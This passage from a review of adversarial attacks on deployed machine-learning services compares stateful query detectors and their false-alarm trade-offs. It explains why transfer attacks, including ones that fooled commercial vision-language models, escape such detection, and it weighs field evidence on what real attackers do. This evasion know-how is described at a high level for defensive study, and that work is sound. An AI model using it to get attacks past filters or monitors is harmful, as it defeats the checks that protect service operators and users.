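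*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* tested stateful detection on a mix of 2,000 stills from video cameras, 5,000 ordinary images and the opening queries of several attacks. Its own detector searches for similar images, then flags a group of them only if a statistical test finds that their scores are dependent over time. During an attack, the score of the original class drifts as each query builds on earlier replies, while the scores of camera stills should vary without such a pattern.

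| Detector | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | False-alarm rate, CIFAR-10 / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% / 91% | 31% / 42% |
| Blacklight, retuned | 67% / 54% | 0% / 0% |
| Similarity and score pattern | 100% / 100% | 0% / 6% |

The paper defines the false-alarm rate both as the share of harmless queries that the detector flagged and as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. The first definition fits the results better, since Blacklight flagged nearly all of the camera stills, which made up 29% of the harmless images. Retuning Blacklight removed the false alarms but let through a third to a half of the attack queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this trade-off as fundamental to the approach.

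The second check also needs at least 15 similar queries before it can detect an attack, and detection took an average of about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. The fastest attacks in earlier sections fooled ordinary networks with a median of 4 to 11 queries, so many would finish before the check began.

Adaptive attackers have substantially reduced the effect of several stateful defences, including Blacklight.

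### Why transfer attacks escape this kind of detection

In a pure transfer attack, all the similar images stay on the attacker's computer, so the service receives only the finished image and has no sequence to compare it with. Even if the service had received the original photograph before, a match would look like an ordinary repost. The embedding attacks that fooled current commercial vision-language models on most images work this way, so stateful detection would not have stopped them.

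Transfer attacks also trigger few flags. If 60% of the finished images get past a filter, an attacker who keeps trying new ones triggers an average of about 0.7 flags per success (0.4/0.6), compared with 79 for the modified RayS attack. Stopping transfer attacks would therefore require a filter that examines single images, or a hardened model.

### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all the attacks on live services described above as tests, mostly through paid prediction APIs. The tests show that the models behind these services are vulnerable, but not that criminals use the same methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes another such test, which used gradients, but acknowledges that a real attacker might simply try random changes instead.

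Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers rely on simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

The researchers also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

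This sample could easily have missed optimised attacks. It contains pages that the detector classified with low confidence, whereas a strong adversarial example is misclassified with high confidence. The project's website provides screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Even if a random sample of 100 contained no optimised pages, their true share could still be as high as about 3%.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's multi-layered spam detection system. The first layers block large-scale activity, including repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The final decision combines several layers and is not immediate, so an attacker gets poor feedback and has to get past every layer.

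In a 2021 contest, participants tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimisation algorithm. Query counts don't measure this human effort, which can be a large part of an attacker's total effort.

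The claim that "real attackers don't compute gradients" is narrower than it may seem, because attackers can learn from a model's replies without computing gradients. The teams in this contest did so, as do Square Attack and RayS. The field evidence suggests that mathematically optimised perturbations are rare, but there is less evidence about attackers who probe a service by hand.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it is not independent confirmation. As of late 2026, documented malicious use of optimised perturbations against deployed services remains rare, and none of these studies identifies a confirmed case.

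One explanation is that attackers have easier options. A criminal has no reason to run an optimiser if an old trick still gets a phishing page past the filter. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove their claim. A successful attack raises no alarm because the filter records the forbidden image as harmless, and a faint perturbation gives a human reviewer little reason to look more closely. Companies that discover an attack may keep it private to avoid helping other attackers. The most detailed field data also date from 2022, before researchers had shown that images made using open encoders could fool commercial vision-language models without any queries.
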